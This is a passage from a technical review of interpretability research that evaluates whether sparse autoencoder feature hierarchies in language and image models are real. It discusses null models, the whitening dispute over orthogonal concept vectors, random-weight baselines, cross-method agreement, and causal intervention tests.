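*When Trees Are Not Enough* also reports interventions on features for the first letters of words. For each letter, the researchers chose the feature that best identified it and either added that feature to the model's activations or removed it. They measured the change in the letter's logit, the score the model gives a possible next token, relative to the other letters. Adding the feature raised this relative logit by an average of 4.79 with the Adaptive Graph SAE and 4.22 with an ordinary SAE. Removing it lowered the relative logit by 3.91 and 3.23, respectively. Both effects were stronger with the Adaptive Graph SAE for 21 of the 26 letters.

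Extra training doesn't explain the improvement. Starting from the same partly trained SAE, the full method strengthened the weaker of the two effects by an average of 0.87 across 13 features, while ordinary training for the same number of steps reduced it by 0.22.

These experiments show that the method gives better control over individual features. They don't test the graph, because they never change a parent to see what happens to its children. Absorption is also best documented in first-letter features, so reducing it would strengthen these features whether or not the links between them exist in the model.

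### How the designs score on a rival's test

*When Trees Are Not Enough* uses three tests on new text to compare its links with those of other designs. The parents must predict the child's contribution better than rival sets do, the child must improve the reconstruction beyond what its parents achieve, and a language model must judge that the relation makes sense. The table gives the percentage of links that passed. The first three columns of results cover links with one parent, and the last also includes sets of several parents where a design allows them.

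| Design | Prediction | Added information | Meaning | All three tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive Graph SAE | 99.8 | 97.0 | 76.9 | 69.6 |
| HSAE | 92.9 | 92.1 | 56.9 | 51.1 |
| Ordinary SAEs, links added later | 71.5 | 75.5 | 69.1 | 40.6 |
| Matryoshka SAE, one parent each | 48.3 | 54.5 | 24.3 | 22.4 |
| Tree SAE | 24.6 | 24.1 | 23.3 | 18.8 |

The prediction and information tests are almost the same as the rules that the Adaptive Graph SAE uses to select its links, so they favour it over designs that select links in other ways. Its near-perfect scores do show that the links hold on new text. The judge of meaning is more independent, because neither its verdicts nor the feature labels affect training.

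The ordinary SAEs come second on meaning, well ahead of both designs with a built-in tree. This reverses Luo and colleagues' ranking, in which a language model accepted more of HSAE's links than of links added to ordinary SAEs. For the ordinary SAEs, Luo and colleagues linked each feature to the most similar one in the next smaller dictionary, while *When Trees Are Not Enough* searched all four dictionaries and kept only links above a threshold of activation similarity. The studies also used different judges, but a better rule for adding links can probably matter more than building a tree into training.

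An experiment on multiple parents supports this. In a fixed ordinary SAE, 35% of parent sets passed the prediction test when they were assembled from separate links, and 66% passed when complete sets competed. Further training guided by the graph raised this to only 73%.

The Tree SAE's 18.8% is hard to reconcile with Cao and colleagues' own results, but the tests and models differ. Cao and colleagues did not test whether a parent predicts its child better than other features do. Their main experiments used GPT-2 small, while the comparison used Gemma 2 2B, for which they had suggested different training settings. About three quarters of the links failed each of the three tests, and mostly the same links failed all of them. That could happen if many of the children had learned very little, and Cao and colleagues list dead features as a limitation. A competitor's implementation of a method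 is rarely the best one, but even an ideal implementation of this method would assign links to features before they had learned anything.

### What a fair comparison would need

The percentages leave out how many links each design produces. HSAE gives a parent to four fifths of the features in its three larger dictionaries, or about 22,900. If 51% of those links pass all three tests, about 11,700 are good. The Adaptive Graph SAE gives parents to 7,091 features, and about 5,100 of those parent sets would pass. The Adaptive Graph SAE is more accurate largely because it is more selective about which features get parents. A comparison should either require the same number of links from each method or show how accuracy changes as each adds links.

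The test should also separate the features from the links between them. Researchers could freeze a set of dictionaries, apply every linking rule to all of them, and then measure what further training adds. They would need several random seeds, since many features change from one run to the next.

*SynthSAEBench* is a good starting point for data with a known answer because it was not built to promote a new hierarchical design. It has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. Of these, 10,880 belong to 128 trees in which a child can fire only with its parent, and the rest belong to no tree. It currently scores how well an SAE recovers features, but it also has the information needed to score links. Its feature directions are nearly at right angles, which would make it a much harder test for the Adaptive Graph SAE than the 24-feature one. But every child has one parent and siblings never fire together,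 which suits the expert dictionaries. A balanced benchmark would also include siblings that can fire together and features with several parents.

In a real model, the best criterion would be one that none of the designs optimizes. Researchers could remove a parent's direction from the activations and check whether the model loses what the children share but keeps what distinguishes them. An independent group, such as Grandien and colleagues, would be better placed to choose these tests than anyone whose own design is being compared.

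## Would the same hierarchy appear in random data or an untrained network?

To learn how often methods find hierarchies that aren't there, researchers have to run them on something without the hierarchy, as Faith and Cranston did when they shuffled the traits of organisms. Comparing the methods with one another isn't enough, because they may all find the same false hierarchy. The clearest dispute of this kind concerns word vectors and began in 2024, when critics showed that nonsense categories seemed to produce the same shapes as categories of animals.

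### The method behind the right angles

Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, studied the last step of a language model. The model has an "unembedding" vector $\gamma(y)$ for every token $y$, and it scores $y$ as the next token by taking the dot product of $\gamma(y)$ with the final activation. Gemma 2B has about 256,000 of these vectors, each with 2,048 dimensions. Park and colleagues took 957 WordNet concepts (593 noun and 364 verb), each with at least 50 words in Gemma's vocabulary.

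They first "whitened" the vectors:

$$g(y) = \mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1/2}\big(\gamma(y) - \mathbb{E}[\gamma]\big)$$

Whitening subtracts the average vector, then stretches and squeezes the space until the vectors vary equally in every direction. For each concept, Park and colleagues then looked for a direction along which the concept's words all had nearly the same projection, well away from the projections of other words. The concept's vector $\ell$ points in that direction, and its length is the average projection of the concept's words. In practice, $\ell$ is similar to the plain average of those words' whitened vectors.

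The right angles follow from a requirement about control. Adding $\ell_{\text{animal}}$ to the final activation raises the score of each word by $\ell_{\text{animal}} \cdot g(y)$. If this is to favour animals in general without favouring dogs over cats, the dot product must be the same for every animal word. Mammals then have the same projection as animals in general, so

$$\ell_{\text{animal}} \cdot (\ell_{\text{mammal}} - \ell_{\text{animal}}) = 0.$$

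According to the theory, the vectors for a set of natural alternatives, such as mammal, bird and fish, also form a simplex, which is a triangle for three categories and a tetrahedron for four.

In Gemma and Llama 3 8B, the cosines for parents and children in WordNet were close to zero, as predicted. But when Park and colleagues left out the whitening step, the right angles in Gemma disappeared. Whitening doesn't affect the model's predictions, because an opposite change to the final activation cancels it out, so we can't use the model's behaviour to decide which geometry is correct. Park and colleagues prefer the whitened one because it should put concepts that can vary independently, such as a text's language and the sex of its subject, at right angles.

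### Why invented categories pass the test

*The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models* reused Park's code with different word lists. One set contained emotions, such as "mirth" and "bliss" under joy and "anguish" under sadness. Another contained five meaningless categories, the first beginning with "toaster", "penguin", "jelly", "cactus" and "submarine". The plots for the nonsense categories showed right angles and a simplex much like those in the plots for animals. Joy and sadness also looked perpendicular, contrary to the post's expectation that opposites would point in opposite directions.

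Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues, in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, explain why. Suppose there are at least as many dimensions as tokens. Whitening can then make all the token vectors perpendicular, whatever they were before. Take a parent concept with $N$ words and a child with $M$ of those words, and let $p$ and $c$ be the averages of their whitened vectors, each of length 1. Only a word's product with itself contributes to a dot product, so

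$$p \cdot c = M \cdot \frac{1}{NM} = \frac{1}{N}, \qquad p \cdot p = N \cdot \frac{1}{N^2} = \frac{1}{N}, \qquad p \cdot (c - p) = 0.$$

The result holds whenever every word on the child's list is also on the parent's, whatever the words mean.

Golechha and colleagues give an example whose vocabulary is the letters a to f. They call a, b and c "bleggs" and make each one its own subcategory. They write the blegg vector as the sum of its three letters, which gives $-2$ instead of 0 for the product above. Park's definition of a vector's length requires the average, which does give 0, so the argument holds despite this small error. Centring also complicates the argument slightly, because $k$ centred vectors add up to zero and can't all be perpendicular. They form the corners of a regular simplex instead, but $p \cdot (c-p)$ is still exactly zero.

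Simplices are even easier to get. Any three points form a triangle unless they lie on a line, and in 2,048 dimensions a handful of category averages will almost never line up. So the simplex formed by Gemma's animal categories is no evidence that the categories are natural. The lengths of the category averages would be more informative, because the average of 100 perpendicular unit vectors has a length of only 0.1, while word vectors that share a component have a longer average.

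But Gemma has about 125 tokens for every dimension, so whitening can't make all the token vectors perpendicular. Golechha and colleagues reply that random vectors in many dimensions are nearly perpendicular anyway, with typical cosines of about $1/\sqrt{2048} \approx 0.02$. They also got similar plots from a random, untrained unembedding matrix. This is a good argument about typical pairs of words, but the dispute is about pairs like "dog" and "cat", which can still be close together because whitening only limits the average over all pairs.

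### What the added controls show

Park's group replied publicly and agreed that the first version of the paper had too few baselines. They also found a flaw in the plot of emotions, which used vectors for sadness and for emotions in general but never estimated one for joy. When they estimated it from the critics' word lists, the cosine between sadness and joy was 0.22. The cosine between sadness and sadness minus joy was 0.68, far from the zero expected for a parent and child. The complaint about opposites was the weakest part of the critique, since "joy" and "sadness" appear in similar sentences and both name emotions.

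The final version of the paper has three controls for the right angles. The first replaces each parent with a randomly chosen concept, and the cosine is then far from zero. This shows that the test doesn't give zero for just any two vectors, but it doesn't answer the critics. If a child with 100 words and an unrelated parent with 300 had perpendicular vectors, the formula for averages would give

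$$\cos(p,\, c-p) = -\sqrt{\frac{M}{M+N}} = -0.5.$$

Meaningless vectors would therefore also fail with random parents and pass with their own.

The second control randomly reassigns the unembedding vectors to words. This turns every concept into a nonsense list, but each child concept's list stays inside its parent's. The cosines stay near zero. Park and colleagues accept that this nesting can explain the near-zero cosines, and their appendix derives the result in much the same way as above.

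For the third control, they estimated each concept's vector from its own random 70% of words, so a child's sample no longer lay entirely inside its parent's. With the real vectors the cosines stayed near zero, but with shuffled vectors they fell to around $-0.2$, which is close to the value expected if the word vectors are perpendicular. For example, with 300 parent words and 100 child words, the samples have 210 and 70 words and share about 49, which gives a cosine of $-0.19$.

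The real vectors do better because animal words share a component, which appears in two samples of animal words even if the samples contain different words. This is a real fact about Gemma, but it concerns the parent more than the hierarchy. Even if the child were a random third of the animal words, with no meaning of its own, an average cosine of just 0.05 between words would raise the result from $-0.19$ to about $-0.05$. A test of the lower level would need to keep the parent's words and shuffle only which child each one belongs to.

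Other results hold up better. Park and colleagues estimated each noun concept's vector from 70% of its words. The other 30% usually had the projection the theory predicts; with shuffled vectors, they projected near zero. Sibling concepts also had similar vectors, but not after shuffling. So Gemma's output vectors cluster by meaning at several levels of WordNet, though Nava and Wyart's account of word co-occurrence could explain that.

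Park and colleagues also report that adding the difference between the animal and plant vectors raised the scores of animal words relative to plant words by an average of 5.1, but changed those of reptiles relative to mammals by only $-0.06$. The change in score is just a dot product between the added vector and the word vectors, whatever the text, so this intervention only measures the same geometry again. The near-zero average for reptiles and mammals also follows from list inclusion, because the animal and plant vectors came from the full lists. The change still varied between individual pairs of mammals and reptiles, with a standard deviation of 1.2.

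Neither side changed its main conclusion. Golechha and colleagues still call the results trivial in high dimensions, and Choe, Veitch and colleagues (2025) still described hierarchy as "represented as orthogonality" when they presented Park's paper at a conference. I think the critics are right about the simplices and about right angles computed from full word lists, but wrong if they mean that the word vectors contain no semantic structure. The dispute covers only the model's last layer. Park and colleagues note that their whitening step doesn't work for internal layers, where most SAE hierarchies come from.

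### SAEs on networks with random weights

For internal layers, the obvious null model is a network that has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained TopK SAEs on trained Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on several altered versions of them. One version had random values for all its weights, with the same mean and variance as the trained weights. Another kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens as they enter the network, and randomised the rest. A third was the model before training. In a final control, each token received a new random vector every time it occurred.

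A language model labelled 100 features from each SAE, and its labels were tested on new examples. In the smallest models, the trained network scored better than the random one. In the largest model, their scores overlapped, while the final control was near chance. The overlap makes sense because a random network still gives "potato" a fairly consistent vector, so an SAE can learn a feature for "potato" that is easy to label.

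The range of tokens each feature responds to is more relevant to hierarchies. The researchers measured how widely each feature's activity was spread across tokens. In trained models the spread increased in later layers, but in random ones it stayed low, with features firing on one or a few tokens. A parent feature for food has to respond to "potato", "cheese" and many other tokens that look nothing alike. Random networks should therefore have few such parents, even when their label scores are high. This is a prediction, because the study didn't link features into hierarchies.

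A random network also has structure. In a toy experiment, the researchers passed Gaussian noise through a small random network. When they analyzed the output with an SAE, it appeared sparser than the noise, and almost as sparse as the output for data built from sparse features. If a linking rule finds 1,000 links in a random network, some may come from the network's architecture and others from the text.

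### SAEs with random parts

Another approach keeps the trained network but limits what the SAE can learn. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (February 2026) tested three such baselines on Gemma 2 2B, with dictionaries of 73,728 features. One fixed the decoder directions at random values, another fixed the encoder, and a third let each decoder direction move only while its cosine with its random starting point stayed at 0.8 or above. The third had the interpretability score of 0.88 mentioned earlier. It explained 79% of the variance in the activations, compared with 85% for a fully trained SAE, and matched or beat the trained SAE at editing facts such as which country Paris is in.

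That baseline is less random than it sounds. A unit vector with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can have a component of length

$$\sqrt{1 - 0.8^2} = 0.6$$

in any new direction. A feature could therefore have a cosine of 0.6 with a real concept, when chance would give about 0.02. The strictly random versions did worse, explaining only 58% and 60% of the variance. At editing, the frozen decoder scored between 0.57 and 0.62, compared with 0.72 to 0.74 for trained SAEs. They still did surprisingly well at identifying concepts such as a text's topic or language from a single feature. At one sparsity setting, the frozen decoder tied with the trained SAE at 0.70. With so many features to choose from, some will match a concept by luck.

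This paper didn't build hierarchies either, but its baselines would work for this test. With a frozen decoder, the directions contain no information about the network, so linking features by direction should produce only chance links. With a frozen encoder, the detectors are random, so linking features by firing patterns shows which links random detectors produce on real activations.

The paper's artificial data would also be useful, because its 3,200 features fire independently in 100 dimensions, so the correct number of parent-child links is zero. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, three of the four SAE designs, including the Matryoshka SAE, recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, although they explained 71% of the variance. TopK, the fourth, recovered 43%. Any hierarchy built by linking these SAEs' features would therefore consist mostly of features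 that aren't in the data.

### Building a null model for a hierarchy

A good null model keeps everything that could produce a hierarchy except the one thing being tested. A single null model can't isolate every possible explanation, so a study needs several.

| Null model | What it keeps | What it removes | Explanation it can rule out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parents matched for frequency | The dictionary and how often features fire | The match between parent and child | Broad features cover almost anything |
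| Shuffled siblings | The top-level parent and the size of each family | The grouping of children below it | Only the top level is real |
| Random weights | The text, tokens and architecture | What the network learned | The text or architecture is enough |
| Correlation without nesting | The strength of association | The inclusion of one concept in another | The method mistakes association for nesting |

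A researcher can match for frequency by comparing the food feature's coverage of hash browns with the coverage by other features that fire about as often. These should be real features, because even Cao and colleagues' meaningless feature would easily outscore an artificial one that fired at random. Real features as common as food might cover hash browns nearly as well.

Testing many pairs can also produce false links by chance. A dictionary of 131,072 features has about 17 billion possible parent-child pairs. If one pair in a million passed by chance, about 17,000 links would be false, or 11% of the 154,316 that Peng and colleagues found before removing indirect ones. Counting the links that survive in a null model gives a direct estimate of the share that are false.

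Shuffling siblings tests the middle levels of a hierarchy. Suppose hash browns sits under potatoes, cheddar sits under cheese, and all four sit under food. If we swap hash browns and cheddar, food still covers both, so the score for the whole tree might barely change. But potatoes should cover cheddar much less well than it covers hash browns. If it doesn't, the data support food as a parent but not the level in between. The crested newts' family tree had the same problem. *HiPACE*, by Zhang and colleagues, uses a shuffled-sibling control.

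Heap and colleagues tested networks with random weights both with and without the trained embeddings, and the same comparison is worth making for concept hierarchies. If the hierarchy of food, potatoes and hash browns appears when only the embeddings are trained, training the later layers isn't needed to explain it. If it appears in neither version, training those layers matters, though the network may still have learned only which words occur together. Word2vec vectors trained on the same text would show how much of the hierarchy can come from co-occurrence without a transformer.

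The last null is harder to build than it sounds. Suppose a parent fires on 10% of inputs and its child on 2%, always with the parent. Their correlation is

$$\frac{0.02 - 0.10 \times 0.02}{\sqrt{0.10 \times 0.90}\,\sqrt{0.02 \times 0.98}} \approx 0.43.$$

For features that are either on or off, the two frequencies and the correlation determine how often they fire together, so we can't remove the nesting without changing at least one of the three. One option is to keep the correlation at 0.43 but let both features fire on 10% of inputs. Each then fires on about 49% of the inputs where the other does, so neither contains the other. If an SAE trained on such data returns a parent and a child, the method has turned an association into a hierarchy. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's experiment with five correlated concepts came close to this.

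The first two nulls reuse an existing SAE, so a researcher can repeat them thousands of times. The other two need a new SAE for every repetition, with the same dictionary size and sparsity and the same linking rule. If $b$ of $B$ null runs produce at least as many links as the real network, the usual estimate of the p-value is

$$\frac{b+1}{B+1},$$

so it takes at least 19 runs to reach 0.05. The SAEs in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* took about 12 hours each on a single GPU, at which rate 19 runs would take nine and a half days.

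## Do different methods and kinds of evidence give the same hierarchy?

A hierarchy could pass every null-model test and still depend on the method that produced it. To address this kind of problem, Whewell proposed comparing classifications based on different sets of traits. For a neural network, we can compare hierarchies from different kinds of SAE, or from different measurements of the same features. We can also change the features while the network runs and see whether the effects fit the hierarchy.

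### Six SAEs and the same images

Grandien and colleagues trained six kinds of SAE on embeddings of web images. Their main results use CLIP, an OpenAI model that learned to match images with captions. Each SAE had about 6,100 features, and 64 of them could be active per image in the comparison.

Four of the designs appeared in earlier sections: the ordinary TopK SAE, the matching-pursuit SAE, the expert dictionaries, and the Matryoshka SAE with nested dictionaries. Another Matryoshka design nests levels of sparsity instead. It adds up the reconstruction errors from the strongest 64 features, the strongest 128, and so on up to the whole dictionary. The remaining SAE divides its features into groups and penalizes activity more in some groups than in others.

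Drawing on older work on taxonomies, Grandien and colleagues set out seven requirements for a good hierarchy and a way to measure each one.

| Requirement | Measure |
|---|---|
| People can understand each feature | How alike the images that activate it are |
| A child is more specific than its parent | Share of links in which the child's images are more alike than the parent's |
| Siblings resemble each other | Similarity between their typical images |
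| An active child implies an active parent | Activation coverage |
| The parent is at least as strong as the child | Share of images where this holds, if both are active |
| An active parent usually has an active child | Share of the parent's images on which some child is active |
| Parent and child get stronger together | Rank correlation between the parent's strength and its strongest child's |

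The last measure can detect a mild form of absorption. Suppose a hash browns feature has strengths 1, 2 and 3 on three images, while the food feature has strengths 3, 2 and 1. Activation coverage is perfect because both features are active on all three images, but the rank correlation is −1 because food gets weaker as hash browns gets stronger. Grandien and colleagues call this soft absorption and found that it persisted even in designs that reduce ordinary absorption.

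The expert design has its own links. For the other five, Grandien and colleagues used 500,000 images and linked $p$ to $c$ as its parent if

$$\frac{\sum_{x:\, z_p(x) > 0} z_c(x)}{\sum_{x} z_c(x)} \ge 0.9.$$

This is activation coverage, except that images on which the child is strongly active count for more. They then removed small isolated families and any feature with more than about 300 children. Features with that many children are often meaningless, like the one Cao and colleagues found. The table gives averages over three random seeds.

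| SAE | Features in the hierarchy | Links | Maximum depth | Features at level 3 or deeper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 2,120 | 3,011 | 3.7 | 80 |
| Grouped penalties | 974 | 2,641 | 2.7 | 3 |
| Matryoshka, nested dictionaries | 1,012 | 1,683 | 3.0 | 2 |
| Matryoshka, nested sparsity | 3,341 | 6,170 | 5.7 | 1,147 |
| Expert dictionaries | 6,137 | 5,776 | 2.0 | 0 |
| Matching pursuit | 0 | 0 | none | 0 |

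Every row used the same embeddings. The matching-pursuit SAE reconstructed them best, leaving 6% of the variance unexplained compared with 11% to 14% for the others, but it had no hierarchy. This is probably because choosing features one at a time keeps similar ones from firing together. When Grandien and colleagues replaced coverage with another measure of similarity, a hierarchy appeared, but its children were almost never more specific than their parents.

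These counts limit how far the hierarchies can agree. Even if every link from the Matryoshka SAE with nested dictionaries also appeared in the one with nested sparsity, those links would make up only 27% of the second SAE's links. Much of this difference may be harmless, since a link that is missing from one hierarchy doesn't contradict another. Two hierarchies would contradict each other if, for example, one put chicken under bird and the other put it under food, with no link to bird. Counting such contradictions would require matching the features of the two SAEs first.

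The number of levels seems to depend more on the SAE than on the network. Grandien and colleagues repeated the experiment with DINOv2, an image model trained without captions. The hierarchies were smaller, but nested sparsity again gave the deepest one, with 6.3 levels, and the expert design again gave exactly two. In the deepest CLIP hierarchy, features at level 2 were clearly more specific than those at level 1, but specificity changed little at deeper levels.

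### Stable counts and stable links

Grandien and colleagues report that their graph statistics hardly changed between seeds, and conclude that the learned structures are not sensitive to the training process. For example, the number of links for the TopK SAE was 3,011, with a standard deviation of 77.

But dictionaries can have the same number of links even when the links themselves differ. The expert design's count has a standard deviation of zero because the design always has 361 broad features with 16 children each, which makes 5,776 links. That count would stay the same even if a new seed replaced every concept in the dictionary. The other designs don't fix their counts in advance, but similar training on similar data could still produce similar totals from different features. Paulo and Belrose's dictionaries shared fewer than half of their features, even with the same size and sparsity.

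As with Peng and colleagues' links, a better test would match the features first. One could then take all the pairs in which one feature is somewhere above another and calculate the fraction that appear in both hierarchies, a measure similar to the taxonomists' consensus index.

### An empty tree and a pun

The expert design guarantees perfect activation coverage, but that didn't make its tree meaningful, at least on CLIP. The images that activated a typical feature were hardly more alike than random images. The score for children being more specific than their parents was near zero, where chance would give 0.5, so the children were usually less specific. The typical images of two features from this SAE had an average similarity of 0.85, against 0.58 to 0.65 for features from the other designs, which suggests that many of its features responded to much the same mixture of images. The sensible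 examples in the original paper on this design came from a language model.

The ordinary TopK SAE did better on meaning. Its child features were usually more specific than their parents, and siblings resembled each other, although parents and children were inconsistent in strength.

In the SAE with nested sparsity, a feature for "pool" had swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiards under it, with billiards divided again into two. Grandien and colleagues attribute the grouping to CLIP's training on captions, where people use "pool" for both a swimming pool and a game.

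Grouping billiards with swimming pools is a mistake as a classification of things in the world, but it may well be natural by the working definition used here, which concerns how CLIP is organised. If the shared word "pool" explains the group, other SAEs trained on CLIP should also put billiards near swimming pools, and SAEs trained on DINOv2 should not. The specificity score can't detect the pun, because pictures of swimming pools and billiard tables together are more varied than pictures of either alone, which makes "pool" look like a good general parent.

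### Features that fire together and lie together

In *The Geometry of Concepts*, Li, Michaud and colleagues (2025) compared two kinds of evidence about the features of a single SAE. They tested whether features that fire together also have similar decoder directions. They used an SAE with about 16,000 features for a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and ran the model on 50,000 documents.

They divided the text into blocks of 256 tokens and recorded which features fired in each. For a pair of features, let $m_{11}$ be the number of blocks in which both fire, $m_{00}$ the number in which neither does, and $m_{10}$ and $m_{01}$ the numbers in which only one does. The phi coefficient is

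$$\phi = \frac{m_{11}m_{00} - m_{10}m_{01}}{\sqrt{(m_{11}+m_{10})(m_{01}+m_{00})(m_{11}+m_{01})(m_{10}+m_{00})}}.$$

Li and colleagues grouped features by the phi coefficient, which measures how strongly two features' firing is correlated across blocks, without using the features' directions. If two features fire together in 8 blocks out of 100, each fires alone in 2, and neither fires in the other 88, then $\phi = 700/900 \approx 0.78$. With two groups, one was mainly active on code and mathematics and the other on English prose. With three, the prose group split roughly into one for short messages and dialogue and one for scientific papers.

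They then grouped the same features by the cosine similarity of their decoder directions and measured how well the two groupings agreed. The agreement was 954 standard deviations above what they got after randomly permuting the labels of the geometric groups. They also trained a classifier to predict a feature's firing group from its direction, and it beat one trained on random directions by 74 standard deviations.

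So the agreement is certainly not due to chance, but it may still be weak, because with 16,000 features even a weak relationship can be many standard deviations from chance. Some agreement is also expected from the way SAEs work. A feature's encoder and decoder directions are usually similar, so two features with similar decoder directions tend to detect similar inputs. Repeating the comparison with an SAE trained on a network with random weights would show how much agreement arises this way.

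The result also shows only groups, not which features are parents of others, because phi is symmetrical, like cosine similarity. Features for "potatoes" and "restaurant" can count as firing together in a block of 256 tokens even if they never fire on the same word. Li and colleagues found agreement between broad regions of the dictionary, which supports at most the top of a hierarchy. When they looked for finer patterns in the decoder directions, such as whether the difference between a country and its capital is the same across countries, they at first found mostly noise. This was partly because unrelated properties such as word length also affected the directions.

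### Families from WordNet

Zhang and colleagues compared an SAE's geometry with a hierarchy that people had made. They took noun families such as fruit from WordNet and looked for them in public TopK SAEs for Pythia 160M. For each family, they used the model's activations to estimate a direction for the parent and one for each child. They scored each direction by its similarity to the SAE's decoder directions, and then calculated

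$$\text{gap} = s_{\text{parent}} - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} s_{\text{child } j}$$

for a family with $K$ children. A large gap means that the dictionary represents the parent better than the children. According to their threshold for when a family direction replaces its children, the gap should be larger in families whose members differ less.

They developed the measure on 50 families, fixed every step of the calculation, and then applied it to new families. After filtering, 75 new families remained at layer 6 and 41 at layer 11. The rank correlation between the predicted threshold and the gap, controlling for family size, was −0.61 at layer 6 and −0.91 at layer 11. The theory predicts negative values. The correlations on the original families were −0.68 and −0.93, so there was little sign of overfitting.

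Zhang and colleagues also shuffled children between families, keeping family sizes the same where possible. None of the 500 shuffles gave as strong a correlation, so the p-value was the lowest possible, $1/501 \approx 0.002$. This makes it unlikely that arbitrary groups of nouns would give the same result. The test may still be too easy to pass, because shuffled families are probably all about equally mixed, and less variation between families leaves less for a correlation to detect. They also say that they didn't match the shuffled groups for word frequency, depth in WordNet and similarity of spelling all at once.

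Before this success, Zhang and colleagues had preregistered a different test, which failed. It measured how often a family's members all activated the same strongest feature. They required a correlation of −0.6 or lower and got +0.41, largely because the score depended on family size. They report this openly, and they froze the new measure before the final test, which was a good safeguard. But the new measure defines a family's direction as the average of its activations at layer 6 and as their main axis of variation at layer 11. At layer 11, results using the average weren't clearly better than those for shuffled families. The agreement between WordNet and the SAE therefore depends on how it is measured.

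Even at its strongest, the result applies only to whole families. It shows that one can partly predict how well a dictionary represents fruit relative to particular fruits, but it doesn't show that the model represents apple as a kind of fruit.

### What should happen when a feature is removed?

Unlike similarity, intervening on the network can test which way a link in the hierarchy runs. Suppose a model has a direction for food and narrower ones for potatoes and cheese. The food direction adds 2 to the score of "eat" as the next word, the potatoes direction adds 1 to "peel", and the cheese direction adds 1 to "melt". Each cell of the table gives the scores of "eat", "peel" and "melt", in that order.

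| Direction removed | Text about potatoes | Text about cheese |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2, 1, 0 | 2, 0, 1 |
| Food | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 1 |
| Potatoes | 2, 0, 0 | 2, 0, 1 |
| Cheese | 2, 1, 0 | 2, 0, 0 |

Removing the parent feature takes away what the two foods have in common and leaves the difference between them. Removing a child feature takes away that difference and leaves what they have in common, but only on texts about that child. Removing its sibling has no effect on those texts. If the "food" feature really responds to restaurant menus, removing it should have a clear effect on menus but little effect on a recipe.

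These predictions assume that the child only adds detail to the parent. In a stricter hierarchy, the child would depend on the parent, as in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's artificial data. If a network worked like this, removing food from an early layer would prevent potatoes from appearing in later layers, and "peel" would fall to 0 as well.

Absorption can make a real link fail the test. If the potatoes feature has absorbed the food concept, switching off the food feature does nothing on texts about potatoes, while switching off the potatoes feature removes both "eat" and "peel". Removing a direction from the activations is therefore safer than switching off an SAE feature.

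The usual scores for interventions can overlook this problem. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) notes that a decoder direction can match a true concept perfectly while the encoder fails to activate it. The paper therefore measures ablation specificity, which is the drop in the target concept after switching off its feature, divided by the average change in all the other concepts. In a toy model with 20 concepts, suppose that switching off hash browns reduces the output for hash browns by 1, the output for food by 1, and nothing else. The average change in the other 19 concepts is $1/19$, so the specificity is 19. This score is high even though the intervention has also removed the parent concept, food. A test of a hierarchy should therefore report the effects on parents and siblings separately.

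### What interventions have shown

Zhang and colleagues added parent and child directions to the activations at layer 6 of Pythia 160M and measured how much the score for the parent category rose relative to others. The table gives the median change.

| Intervention | Change in the parent category's relative score |
|---|---|
| Add the parent direction | +0.0523 |
| Add a child direction | +0.0523 |
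| Add the reversed parent direction | −0.0474 |
| Add a random direction | −0.0003 |
| Remove the parent direction | −0.0086 |

The directions have a real effect, since reversing them reverses the effect and random directions do almost nothing. But the effect is small, because a change of 0.05 in this score raises the odds of the parent category by about 5%. Removing the parent direction had only about a sixth of the effect of adding it, so the model may not rely much on that direction in ordinary text.

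The equal effects of parent and child are compatible with the hierarchy. In Zhang and colleagues' theory, each child direction contains the parent's, so adding "apple" should also promote fruit. But the medians agree to four decimal places, which suggests that the two directions were nearly the same in many families. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the effect belongs to the family as a whole, not to a distinct parent. Going further would require removing the shared part from each child direction, then checking whether "apple" still promotes apples over pears while "fruit" promotes both equally.

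Another of their experiments is weaker evidence for a hierarchy than it seems. They combined the activations for one to four child concepts of the same family and found that activity along the parent direction rose with the number of children. If each child's activation contains some of the parent direction, adding them together must produce this increase, whether or not the model ever combines them that way.

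*Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* has evidence from outside SAEs. Its method works on the neurons inside a layer. It puts their activations into a matrix $A$, with a column for each token, and approximates it as

$$A \approx ZY,$$

where each column of $Z$ is a small group of neurons and $Y$ contains the strength of each group on each token, which can't be negative. When the researchers applied the method again to the groups themselves, groups for JavaScript and Python combined into one for programming. That alone is weak evidence, because a method that combines features will produce a higher level from almost any set of them.

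The neurons are more informative. Groups for different days of the week shared a core set of neurons, and each day also had its own neurons that promoted or suppressed it. This is close to the pattern in the table of predictions, with a common part for the parent and a separate part for each child. SAEs have also found features for days and times, which gives some support across methods. However, the days of the week are an unusually tidy family, and much of what language models represent may not divide so neatly.

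The interventions with the Adaptive Graph SAE changed individual letter features, not the links between them. Chanin and colleagues' test on "short" gave evidence about a link, because removing the parent's direction from the child removed the effect on the first letter. So the best causal evidence for a hierarchy so far comes from spelling, where the existence of a hierarchy was not in dispute.

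### A causal test can also fit too much

Joshi and colleagues warn that an intervention shows only that a change in one place affects behaviour under the conditions tested. It doesn't show that this place is the only mechanism, or that the effect will carry over to new prompts, so interventions aren't a final test of what the model uses.

A more serious objection applies when researchers search for the part of the network to change. Causal abstraction is a framework for testing whether a network carries out a proposed algorithm. Suppose the algorithm first works out whether a text is about food and then which food. A researcher runs the network on one text, replaces some of its activations with those from another text, and checks whether the output changes as the algorithm's output would if the result of its "food" step were swapped. Because that step may not correspond to particular neurons,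 a learned function called an alignment map first converts the activations into new coordinates. The researcher swaps some of those coordinates and converts the result back. The interchange intervention accuracy is the proportion of swaps that produce the predicted output.

In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that if the alignment map between a network's activations and an algorithm's variables can be of any form, any algorithm for a task can be mapped onto any network that solves it. They assume that different inputs always produce different activations, that each layer has some activation for every possible output, and that the network has room for the algorithm's steps. A complicated enough map can then act as a lookup table, so one researcher could show that a network recognises food before potatoes while another shows the reverse for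 the same network.

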